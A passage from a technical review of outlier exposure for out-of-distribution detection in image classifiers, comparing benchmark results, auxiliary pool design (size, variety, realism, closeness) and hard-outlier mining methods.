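|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 89.0 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 83.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 48.0 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 99.2 |
| Places365 | 53.9 | 94.6 | 74.1 | 88.2 |

Without the synthetic sets of noise and blobs, the gain shrinks from 24 points to 14 on Places365 and from 15 to 10 on CIFAR-100, the two harder tasks. It hardly changes on CIFAR-10. The remaining gains are still substantial.

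The differences between individual test sets are larger still.

| Known classes | Test outliers | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: outlier exposure | FPR95: ordinary | FPR95: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Icons and emoji | 96.4 | 99.8 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | Photographed letters | 97.9 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 scenes | 87.8 | 96.2 | 47.5 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 87.9 | 93.3 | 43.5 | 28.0 |
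| CIFAR-100 | Places365 scenes | 74.2 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | 75.4 | 75.7 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-1K images | 63.0 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 65.3 |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 87.5 |

The house-number classifier is the best evidence that the pool doesn't have to look like the test outliers. Its pool held natural photographs, yet it became much better at detecting drawn icons and photographed letters. To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed number icons, as well as letters that can pass for digits, such as "O" and "l". House numbers are an easy case, though, because digits look so different from other images. Once a classifier has learned to tell them from ordinary photographs, it can reject almost anything else.

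At the other extreme, the CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images rose by only 0.3 points, and its AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%. In the reverse test, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images rose by 5.4 points. A likely reason for the difference is that many CIFAR-10 images resemble classes in CIFAR-100, such as pickup trucks, wolves and leopards, while most CIFAR-100 images, such as those of bottles and apples, look like nothing in CIFAR-10.

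The Places365 classifier had the same difficulty with scenes from 69 categories outside its own 365. Outlier exposure made it far better at telling scenes from photographs of objects, but barely helped it tell unknown kinds of scenes from known ones. Both failures fit the density-ratio formula. An unfamiliar scene has more in common with the labelled scenes than with most images in an object-centred pool, so even the ideal classifier would give it fairly high confidence.

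### A comparison under one protocol

Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure more uniformly in OpenOOD v1.5. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, repeated each experiment three times, and reported results for near and far outliers separately. Their test sets include no synthetic noise. They drew the training outlier pools from ImageNet classes that do not occur in the test outliers: 597 classes for the CIFAR datasets and 800 for ImageNet-200. The far outliers for ImageNet-200 are textures, photographs of wild species from iNaturalist, and a selection from OpenImages.

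| Known classes | Near AUROC: ordinary training | Near AUROC: outlier exposure | Far AUROC: ordinary training | Far AUROC: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

Outlier exposure clearly improves detection on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, it improves detection of near outliers by 1.5 points but worsens detection of far ones by 1.1. That loss is small but probably not due to chance, since the standard deviation across training runs was 0.2 points or less for both methods.

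The gain of 8 points on near outliers for CIFAR-100 is an average over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet comes from the same source as the pool, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score to that similarity. The gain can therefore be consistent with the earlier result, in which the CIFAR-100 classifier made almost no progress on CIFAR-10 images. If the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images had stayed at about 80%, an AUROC of about 96% on Tiny ImageNet would be enough to produce the average.

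#### Detectors that use no outliers

Confidence is the weakest reasonable baseline. Zhang and colleagues also tested many detectors that need no pool, and several of them did better than outlier exposure on far outliers. Four of them work as follows.

- LogitNorm changes the training loss. It divides the logits by the length of the logit vector, so that the network cannot reduce its loss simply by making every logit larger.
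- G-ODIN, a trained successor to ODIN, splits the classifier's output into two parts, one of which learns to indicate whether an image is in-distribution.
- KNN leaves training alone and measures how far an image's features lie from those of the most similar training images.
- ASH also works on a finished classifier. It sets most of the values in a late layer to zero before the network computes its logits.

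| Method | Far AUROC: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 90.7 | 77.8 | 90.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0 | 81.4 | 89.0 |
| LogitNorm | 96.7 | 81.5 | 93.0 |
| G-ODIN | 95.5 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| KNN | 93.0 | 82.4 | 93.2 |
| ASH | 78.5 | 80.6 | 93.9 |

On ImageNet-200, 12 of the 20 post-hoc detectors had a higher far AUROC than outlier exposure. Anyone mainly worried about far outliers on that benchmark could therefore detect them better without collecting a pool or retraining the classifier.

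It is hard to know in advance which detector to use. ASH gave the best result in the last column but the worst in the first, where it scored 12 points below plain confidence. G-ODIN did well on far outliers for ImageNet-200, but its AUROC on near outliers was 77.3%, six points below plain confidence. Picking the best of the other detectors after seeing the results makes outlier exposure look worse than it would to someone who had to choose beforehand.

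The competing post-hoc detectors also use some outliers, because the benchmark chooses their settings with small validation sets of outliers. For ImageNet-200, that set comes from the same OpenImages selection as one of the far test sets, although the images are different. A validation set needs far less outlier data than a training pool, but an operator would still have to find it.

Outlier exposure had the highest AUROC on near outliers of any method in the comparison on all three benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, the next best method was RotPred, which trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as what it shows. RotPred's near AUROC was 92.7%. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which blends pairs of labelled images during training, had a near AUROC of 84.1%, only 0.7 points lower than outlier exposure, and its far AUROC of 90.8% was higher.

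Newer methods that use outliers did not improve on the original either. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with MCD, UDG and MixOE, published between 2019 and 2023, on the same pools. Their near AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were 91.0%, 89.9% and 88.7%, against 94.8% for outlier exposure. MixOE, which blends labelled images with pool images, scored barely higher than an ordinary classifier.

### Artificial outliers made inside the network

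In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested a recent alternative under the same protocol. Their method makes its own outliers from labelled data, but it creates them in the network's feature space instead of generating pictures.

Wang and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier until the features of each class form a tight cluster and all the clusters are about equally far from a common centre. They then mix the features of two images from different classes. The mixture falls between the two clusters, which puts it closer to the centre. With ten evenly spaced classes, an equal mixture of two cluster averages is two thirds as far from the centre as the clusters are. An auxiliary output trains the network to keep such mixtures close to the centre, so that a short distance from the centre indicates an outlier. They discard this output after training and use an ordinary post-hoc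 score.

| CIFAR-10 | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.1 | 95.7 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| BootOOD | 92.4 | 96.3 | 31.3 | 33.1 |

FPR95 here follows OpenOOD's definition and measures the rate of false alarms. BootOOD comes within two points of outlier exposure on near AUROC and is slightly ahead on far AUROC. Its far FPR95 is almost three times that of outlier exposure, which is odd given its better far AUROC. The paper reports the same value, 33.13%, for a different method on CIFAR-10 and for BootOOD on ImageNet-200, so it may be a copying error.

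Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beats outlier exposure on near outliers for CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 83.1%. But the benchmark's own figure for outlier exposure, which Zhang and colleagues measured with the same type of network and the same test sets, is higher, at 88.3%.

BootOOD's lead over other methods that don't use outliers is also doubtful on CIFAR-10, because the rerun of LogitNorm in the new experiments evidently failed. The LogitNorm classifier had an accuracy of only 59.6% and a near AUROC of 65.6%. Zhang and colleagues had obtained a near AUROC of 92.3% with LogitNorm, about the same as BootOOD's.

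Wang and colleagues tried five scores and used a different one for each dataset. They say they chose the scores using only in-distribution validation images, but nobody can measure how well a score detects outliers from those images alone. The choice matters because a score based on the length of the feature vector had an AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 but 43.1%, worse than chance, on CIFAR-100.

BootOOD shows that a classifier can get close to outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 without any real outliers, but this doesn't establish that the pool is unnecessary.

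### Learning two sets of features

Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, keeps the pool but drops the uniform target. It compares how well two descriptions fit an image's features, one learned from labelled images and the other from pool images.

Each description is a subspace, a limited set of directions in which features may vary. For CIFAR-10 there are 64 directions in each. Let the columns of $U_{\text{in}}$ be the directions learned from labelled images and those of $U_{\text{aux}}$ the directions learned from the pool. The network's features for an image, scaled to length 1 and measured from the average of the corresponding group, are $\hat z_{\text{in}}$ and $\hat z_{\text{aux}}$. The detection score is

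$$S(x) = \big\|\hat z_{\text{aux}} - U_{\text{aux}}U_{\text{aux}}^{\top}\hat z_{\text{aux}}\big\|^2 - \big\|\hat z_{\text{in}} - U_{\text{in}}U_{\text{in}}^{\top}\hat z_{\text{in}}\big\|^2$$

Multiplying by $UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the features that lies along the learned directions, so each term measures the error in reconstructing the features from one subspace. If the error is 0.6 for the pool's subspace and 0.1 for the labelled one, the score is 0.5 and the image looks in-distribution. A negative score suggests an outlier.

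Training adjusts the network and both subspaces together. It lowers the error of each group in its own subspace, penalises errors below a set margin in the other group's subspace, and discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. The margin penalty matters most, since without it the share of outliers accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.4% to 29.2%.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet for ten epochs with Tiny ImageNet as the pool. They set the threshold to keep 95% of CIFAR-10 images and counted the outliers accepted. On average, plain confidence accepted 52.2% of outliers, with an AUROC of 90.6%. Outlier exposure accepted 13.8%, with an AUROC of 97.5%, and RecOE accepted 4.4%, with an AUROC of 98.7%. Mahalanobis++, a recent post-hoc detector that measures how far an image's normalised features lie from the class averages, accepted 19.6%, with an AUROC of 95.9%. It therefore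 achieved most of the AUROC gain over plain confidence without a pool.

The results on individual test sets show where the differences come from. Shen and colleagues took this table's outlier exposure figures from an earlier paper. iSUN is another collection of scenes.

| Test outliers | Outlier exposure | Mahalanobis++ | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 21.8 | 15.7 | 11.3 |
| Places365 | 44.9 | 45.3 | 8.3 |
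| iSUN | 0.0 | 18.6 | 0.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0 | 16.6 | 0.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Outlier exposure's lead over Mahalanobis++ comes almost entirely from iSUN and the resized LSUN images. It does no better on Places365 and worse on textures. Zhang and colleagues exclude resized LSUN from their benchmark because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. The outlier pool also consists of shrunken photographs, so a perfect result on resized LSUN may partly reflect traces of resizing.

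RecOE's advantage, by contrast, comes from the two sets on which outlier exposure does poorly. The fall from 44.9% to 8.3% on Places365 is by far the largest, and it is hard to attribute to an easy test set. But none of the five sets contains near outliers for CIFAR-10, so this experiment doesn't show whether RecOE could solve the problem of CIFAR-100 images.

A smaller experiment gives some reason for caution. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 ImageNet classes and used 800 others as the pool, so the labelled and pool images came from the same collection. At one strict threshold, RecOE accepted fewer outliers than outlier exposure, 63.6% against 69.2%, but its AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was five points lower, at 80.8%. They also report a large gain for a classifier of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

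### Why the baselines differ

Scores for plain outlier exposure vary widely between papers, even on CIFAR-10. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) reports a much stronger baseline than Shen and colleagues do. Lei, Ji and Liu used 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, as their outlier pool. The table includes their baseline with the other CIFAR-10 results, with a slash separating the near and far figures.

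| Source | Pool | Network | Test sets | What FPR95 counts | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 80 Million Tiny Images | Wide ResNet | Eight, three of them synthetic | False alarms | 9.5 | 97.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 597 ImageNet classes, following OpenOOD | ResNet-18 | Two near / four far | False alarms | 19.7 / 11.4 | 94.1 / 95.7 |
| Lei and colleagues | 300K Random Images | Wide ResNet | Six | Outliers accepted | 4.3 | 98.6 |
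| Shen and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet | Five, none of them near | Outliers accepted | 13.8 | 97.5 |

Only the AUROC figures can be compared across all four rows, but they depend on the test sets. An average over a near group that is half CIFAR-100 images will be lower than one over scenes and textures, however good the detector is.

The last two rows are the closest match, since both use a 40-layer Wide ResNet of the same width and the same version of FPR95. Their ordinary classifiers also detected outliers about equally well, with AUROCs of 89.6% and 90.6% when scored by confidence. Yet after outlier exposure, Shen and colleagues' classifier accepted three times the share of outliers. The number of test sets cannot explain this by itself, because adding a sixth set with no errors would only lower their average to about 11%. The pool is the most obvious remaining difference,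 although the choice of test sets and the training schedule may contribute.

The results of outlier exposure also depend on the network. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate after outlier exposure of 9.5% with a Wide ResNet and 14.0% with an All Convolutional Network. They also compared fine-tuning with training from scratch and found that the training schedule affects the result. Lei and colleagues found that changing the score made little difference. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, using the largest logit instead of confidence lowered the share of outliers accepted only slightly, from 4.25% to 4.12%.

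CIFAR-100 remains much harder, even with the strong baseline. Outlier exposure lowered the share of outliers accepted from 80.8% to 46.5% and raised the AUROC from 74.7% to 89.8%. An older post-hoc detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from the class averages, accepted 46.4% and had an AUROC of 87.4%. At the threshold used to measure acceptance, training with the pool therefore worked no better than applying a better score to an ordinary classifier. The results also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points for both methods.

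These differences affect how much of a new method's lead can be credited to the method itself. RecOE accepted 4.36% of outliers on CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as its pool, while plain outlier exposure accepted 4.25% with 300K Random Images. The test sets are not identical, so these figures can't show which method is better, but changing the pool may improve detection as much as changing the method.

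## What kinds of images should the auxiliary pool contain?

Pools differ in size, in how varied and realistic their images are, and in how closely those images resemble the known classes. Few experiments change one of these properties while holding the others fixed. The clearest evidence is that a pool can be far smaller than 80 million images if it is varied. The evidence on realism and resemblance to the known classes is more mixed.

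### Size

Brief fine-tuning uses only about 1% of Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection was only negligibly worse when they limited the pool even further, to 50,000 images (one in every 1,600), though they give no figures. Over ten epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR, each of these images would come up about 20 times, so repeating the same outliers evidently did little harm.

A recent experiment on a different task suggests the same conclusion. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trains a network to find and label objects in street photographs, using a generative model to paint unfamiliar objects into the training photographs as outliers. A quarter of the 15,604 labelled outliers gave most of the improvement in detecting unknown objects, with almost no change in accuracy on known ones. Using more outliers improved detection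 of unknown objects further but began to reduce accuracy on known objects.

This helps anyone who cannot collect a large pool. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from sound recordings. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, so it is hard to collect a varied set of recordings of them.

### Variety

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as the pool, and detection hardly improved over ordinary training. A shortage of images probably doesn't explain this. The lack of variety in CIFAR-10's ten classes could, but some of those classes also resemble CIFAR-100 classes, so the uniform penalty may have worked against the labelled task.

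They tested variety more directly with a CIFAR-10 classifier, varying the number of CIFAR-100 classes in the pool. The first and last rows below come from their main experiments.

| Pool | Images available | Average AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.2 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 5,000 | 78.5 |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 15,000 | 85.1 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 25,000 | 85.3 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | about 80 million | 90.5 |

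Ten classes gave more than half of the total gain, and classes beyond the first 30 added almost nothing. The number of images grew with the number of classes, so the first increase could come partly from having more images. If the average includes CIFAR-100 test images, as the main results do, adding classes also made the pool more similar to one of the test sets. The remaining five-point gap between 50 classes and Tiny Images suggests that a web collection contains useful images that CIFAR-100 lacks.

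*DOS* (2023) studies variety without using class labels. It groups pool images into clusters of similar images and finds that subsets drawn from more clusters lead to better detection.

The street-scene experiment tests whether variety in the pool helps, apart from which kinds of object it contains. Its outliers come from 90 kinds of object, 20 of which also occur in the test sets. Without those 20, the network still detected unknown objects, but less well overall. The paper attributes the decline to the loss of variety, not to the loss of objects that match the test sets. That may be right, but removing the 20 kinds causes both losses, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

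Even a varied collection of photographs may not prepare a classifier for images of another type. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tests outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using OpenOOD's pool of 597 ImageNet classes. Detection improved on most test sets with unknown classes, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which the paper says differ too much from natural photographs. However, a pool of photographs helped Hendrycks and colleagues' house-number classifier detect drawn icons. How far the benefit extends seems to depend on the known classes as well as the pool.

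### When a few outlier images are enough

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) studied a different task and reports results that seem to contradict all this. Detection was good with a few hundred outliers, fair with one, and excellent with none.

In their one-versus-rest task, a single class is known. For example, the network trains on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and a pool of other images, and must then tell new aeroplanes from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The experiment repeats this with each class in turn and averages the AUROC. For CIFAR-10, the pool is Tiny Images without any CIFAR images. For a second set of tasks, built from 30 ImageNet classes, the pool is ImageNet-22K without ImageNet-1K.

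With only one known class, there are no class probabilities to make uniform. The main method is therefore a binary discriminator, trained from scratch to separate the known class from the pool. Liznerski and colleagues compare it with hypersphere classification, which treats

$$e^{-\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

as the probability that image $x$ belongs to the known class, where $\phi(x)$ is the network's feature vector. This probability is 1 at the origin, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Training therefore gathers the known images around one point and pushes pool images away from it.

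With the full pool, the discriminator had an AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on the ImageNet tasks. Hypersphere classification was within half a point of that on both. CSI, the best earlier method that used neither outliers nor pretrained features, had 94.3% and 91.6%. On the ImageNet tasks, about 256 random pool images were enough for the discriminator to beat CSI.

Hypersphere classification did better than the discriminator when there were very few outliers, probably because it can learn something from the known images alone, by gathering them together, whereas a discriminator learns only from the contrast with the pool. The discriminator overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet.

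#### A single outlier

Liznerski and colleagues then searched for the best and worst single outlier for each known class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of hypersphere classification ranged from 43.3% with the worst image to 77.7% with the best. On ten ImageNet classes, hypersphere classification reached 79.3% with the best image, and the discriminator's AUROC ranged from 26.3% to 75.5%. At 26.3%, the discriminator usually ranked outliers as more familiar than images of the known class.

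The search used the test results to choose the images, so its highest figures cannot be relied on in practice. With hypersphere classification, one ideal image worked about as well as 32 random ones. The worst images often had colours similar to those of the known class, so an outlier that resembles the known class can be a poor choice when it is the only one used.

#### No outliers

For the result with no outliers, Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions on 400 million pairs. They gave it two captions, such as "a photo of an airplane" and "a photo of something", and measured the similarity between each caption's features and the image's. If the similarities are 0.25 for "airplane" and 0.22 for "something", the method multiplies both by 100 and applies softmax, which gives "something" a probability of about 5%. A high probability for "something"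 marks the image as an outlier.

CLIP had an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the ImageNet tasks without any training images from either task. On handwritten digits, its AUROC was only 59.0%, but fine-tuning with known images and a pool of handwritten characters raised it to 96.0%.

CLIP had already been trained on an enormous variety of images, and the caption also names the known class, so this result does not show that varied images are unnecessary. But CLIP's features cannot explain the results with one or 256 outliers, because those networks were trained from scratch.

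#### Why the task matters

The number of known classes is a better explanation. A network can learn to tell cars from beavers by learning what cars look like, and most other things lack those features. Liznerski and colleagues found that a pool containing a single CIFAR-100 class, such as beavers, gave good detection in the one-versus-rest task, though adding classes improved it further.

If the known classes are ten kinds of animal and vehicle and the auxiliary pool contains only beavers, learning to recognise beavers may be easier than learning what the ten classes have in common. A network that learns only to recognise beavers will flag them but miss other outliers. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the auxiliary images.

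Liznerski and colleagues also reversed their task, treating all classes but one as known and using the remaining class as the test outliers. The networks then needed more pool images to do well. This fits the explanation, because the known group became more varied while the sources of the images stayed the same. Outlier exposure is usually applied to classifiers with many known classes, so the result with 256 images is a poor guide to how large their pools should be.

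More images do not help if the pool has little to do with the task. When the task was to detect defects in manufactured goods, the number of ImageNet photographs in the pool made little difference. Even with the full pool, hypersphere classification had an AUROC of about 70% and the discriminator 66%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method.

### A mathematical argument for variety

Suppose that outliers in use come in $N$ equally common kinds and that the pool contains $k$ of them. Let $m_{\text{seen}}$ be the share of outliers the detector misses among the kinds in the pool, and $m_{\text{unseen}}$ the share it misses among the others. Its overall miss rate is

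$$m = \frac{k}{N}\,m_{\text{seen}} + \Big(1-\frac{k}{N}\Big)\,m_{\text{unseen}}$$

Training directly lowers only $m_{\text{seen}}$. If $m_{\text{seen}}$ is 5% and the pool covers 10 kinds out of 100, the overall miss rate could be from 0.5% to 90.5%. If the pool covers 50 kinds, the range is 2.5% to 52.5%. Adding more images of the original ten kinds could lower the 90.5% to 90% at best, by reducing $m_{\text{seen}}$ to zero.

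Learning theory offers a more general version that does not require counting kinds. With high probability over the choice of $n$ pool images,

$$m_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat m_{\text{pool}} + d + c_n$$

Here $m_{\text{test}}$ is the miss rate on the test outliers, and $\hat m_{\text{pool}}$ is the miss rate on the $n$ pool images used in training. $d$ is the largest difference between a detector's miss rates on the test outliers and on the pool's source, over all detectors the network could learn. The last term, $c_n$, accounts for the fact that the $n$ images may not represent that source well, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

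In this formula, adding images from the same source reduces $c_n$, while using a more varied source can reduce $d$. Once $c_n$ is small, adding more images from that source hardly helps, which fits the finding that 50,000 Tiny Images did almost as well as the whole collection.

The argument for variety depends on several assumptions, all of which real pools can break.

First, the added kinds of image must occur in use. Adding thousands of kinds of photograph may not reduce $d$ if the actual outliers are handwritten digits. It can even increase $d$ by making the relevant kinds a smaller part of the pool.

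Images in the pool must also look like images of the same kind that the classifier receives in use. The traces of resizing that Bitterwolf and colleagues observed violate this requirement. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the broader problem. If the pool and the training images come from different datasets, the network tends to learn the difference in style between them and becomes less reliable on new outliers.

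The network must be able to keep $\hat m_{\text{pool}}$ low as the pool becomes more varied. A large network trained for long enough probably can, but ten epochs of fine-tuning may not be enough for a small one.

The detector must also accept images of the known classes. The formula counts only missed outliers, so a detector that flagged every image would satisfy it perfectly. If the pool contains known-class images, a low miss rate on the pool means flagging images that the detector should accept.

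Even if all these assumptions hold, a lower upper limit on the error does not prove that the error is lower. The limit is very loose because it allows for a detector that misses every outlier of an unseen kind. Real networks do much better because different kinds of object share features. These shared features probably explain why detection improved so little between 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes.

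### Realism

The simplest artificial outliers are known-class images with added noise. Hendrycks and colleagues tried these and found that the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

Generative models can produce images for the auxiliary pool. In *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2022) trained classifiers on generated samples that, according to the models, had low likelihood under the known data. These classifiers tended to detect outliers better than classifiers trained on uniform noise.

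Hendrycks and colleagues compared real images with the output of Lee and colleagues' generative adversarial network (GAN). They trained a Wide ResNet alongside the GAN, then fine-tuned the ResNet with Tiny Images.

| Known classes | Measure | Ordinary training | With GAN images | With GAN images, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (false alarms) | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
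| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (false alarms) | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

The real images clearly helped a lot. The GAN images helped a little on AUROC but increased false alarms on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues had reported a better result for the GAN images, partly because they tuned a separate network for each test set, while Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for all of them.

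The two sources of outliers differed in variety as well as realism. The GAN had learned from CIFAR images and could produce only a narrow range of pictures, whereas Tiny Images covers much of what people photograph. Tiny Images worked better than this GAN in the experiment, but its greater variety could account for much of the gap.

Image generators have since improved a lot. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) describes Dream-OOD, which makes outliers for the known classes with a diffusion model, a generator that produces a picture by gradually removing noise. The paper compares 100,000 of these images with 300K Random Images, the cleaned subset of Tiny Images, as outliers for training a CIFAR-100 classifier under the same configuration.

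| Pool | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 generated images | 40.31 | 90.15 |
| 300K Random Images | 54.32 | 91.34 |

The generated images were much better at the strict threshold, and the real ones were slightly better over all thresholds. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same four figures, so it is not an independent test.

Good generated outliers can therefore compete with real ones on at least one task. Using a modern generator saves the work of assembling and cleaning a pool, but the generator still gets its variety from the huge collection of real images it was trained on.

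### Closeness to the known classes

Lee and colleagues argued that the most useful outliers lie close to the known classes. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a set of such outliers in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first as a harder test and then for training. They define near outliers as images that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes.

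They trained a GAN to produce these images by adding two terms to the generator's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{near}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{LPIPS}(x, G(z))\big] - \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{MI}(G(z))\big]$$

$G(z)$ is a generated image and $x$ is a real training image. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a pretrained network, so minimising it keeps the generated images visually close to the real ones.

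Mutual information (MI) measures how much several classifiers disagree about an image. It is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one classifier is certain an image shows a cat and another is certain it shows a dog, MI is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If both give cat and dog 50% each, they are unsure but agree, and MI is zero. The minus sign rewards the generator for images the classifiers disagree about, since disagreement suggests that an image belongs to no known class.

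For CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues used mutual information to measure disagreement among six classifiers, and kept only images that scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit removes images that probably belong to a known class, and the upper limit removes images that are too different from those classes. In the ImageNet version of the set, they found patches of the original classes arranged so oddly that the pictures were unrecognisable.

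They then trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with three different pools. The table gives AUROC, excluding cases where the pool and the test outliers came from the same dataset.

| Network | Pool | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50 | House numbers | – | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 83.0 | – | 83.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Generated near outliers | 87.0 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
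| Wide ResNet | None | 81.5 | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| Wide ResNet | House numbers | – | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.5 | – | 83.0 |
| Wide ResNet | Generated near outliers | 87.2 | 84.3 | 85.6 |

The generated images gave the best result in every column, even for house numbers, which look nothing like them. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that closer pools work better, ranking CIFAR-10 second and house numbers last of the three. For the Wide ResNet, though, the CIFAR-10 and house-number pools were only 0.2 points apart on Tiny ImageNet.

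These pools differ in variety as well as closeness. The generated images derive from 100 classes, while each of the other pools has ten, so variety may explain part of the advantage. The experiment also does not compare the generated images with a large, varied pool of real images, but it does show that a pool image can be useful without depicting a recognisable object.

*RODEO* (2025) generates outliers by altering known images and uses them to train detectors that must withstand deliberately manipulated inputs. Its outliers scored higher than the alternatives on both closeness and diversity and gave the best detection, so it is again difficult to separate the effects of the two.

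Another way to avoid easy cues is to take the known classes and the pool from the same collection. Shen and colleagues did this in their experiment with 100 known ImageNet classes, but they don't report a comparable result with a pool from another collection, so it is unclear whether the shared source helped.

In their experiments on text, Hendrycks and colleagues found that filtering and reformatting the pool to look more like the labelled text improved detection significantly. Without these changes, the network could tell the pool from the labelled text by superficial features and learn little about their content.

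### Why both easy and hard outliers help

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave more weight to the pool images that were hardest for the classifier. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of images such as noise. They give no figures for either effect.

Hard images are useful because the uniform penalty has a larger gradient on them. For the brick wall that a classifier was 91% sure was a truck, the gradient on the truck logit was 0.81. If the classifier's largest probability for an image of noise is only 12%, the gradient on that class's logit is 0.02. The wall therefore produces a much larger correction, which also affects how the classifier separates real trucks from things that resemble them.

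The classifier may still need noise images in the pool, even though their gradient is small. Training changes weights that affect every prediction, so the classifier's confidence on noise can rise while it learns about walls. The penalty will grow in response and push that confidence back down only if the pool contains noise or images with similar features.

Easy outliers help keep confidence low across a wide range of images, while hard ones refine the boundary around the known classes. Hard outliers also carry a risk, because some images that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class, such as trucks, may belong to that class.

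## How are the most useful images picked from a large pool?

Standard outlier exposure draws pool images at random, and the classifier soon gives near-uniform predictions for most of them. The gradient on each logit is $f_k - 1/K$, so these images contribute almost nothing to training. If the largest of ten probabilities for a photograph of clouds has fallen to 10.1%, the gradient on that logit is 0.001. It would take 810 such photographs to match the gradient of 0.81 from the earlier brick wall image, and each one takes as much computation as the brick wall.

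In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a background class for outliers, using random images from 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. After 30 of the 100 epochs, they scored 400,000 images from the pool and found that most had a background-class probability close to 1. The gradient from these images is close to zero, because it is proportional to one minus that probability.

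### Mining hard images

Chen and colleagues address this by scoring many pool images and training on a selected subset. They call the basic version NTOM, for natural training with informative outlier mining. On CIFAR-10, each epoch goes as follows.

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the pool.
2. Run them through the current network and record each image's background-class probability.
3. Sort the images from the lowest probability to the highest, which puts the hardest first.
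4. Skip the first 50,000.
5. Train for one epoch on the next 100,000, together with the 50,000 labelled images.

Step 4 skips a share $q$ of the images, here 12.5%, because some of the hardest images in Tiny Images are near-copies of CIFAR images. Chen and colleagues chose $q$ using 10,000 other images from Tiny Images, not the test outliers.

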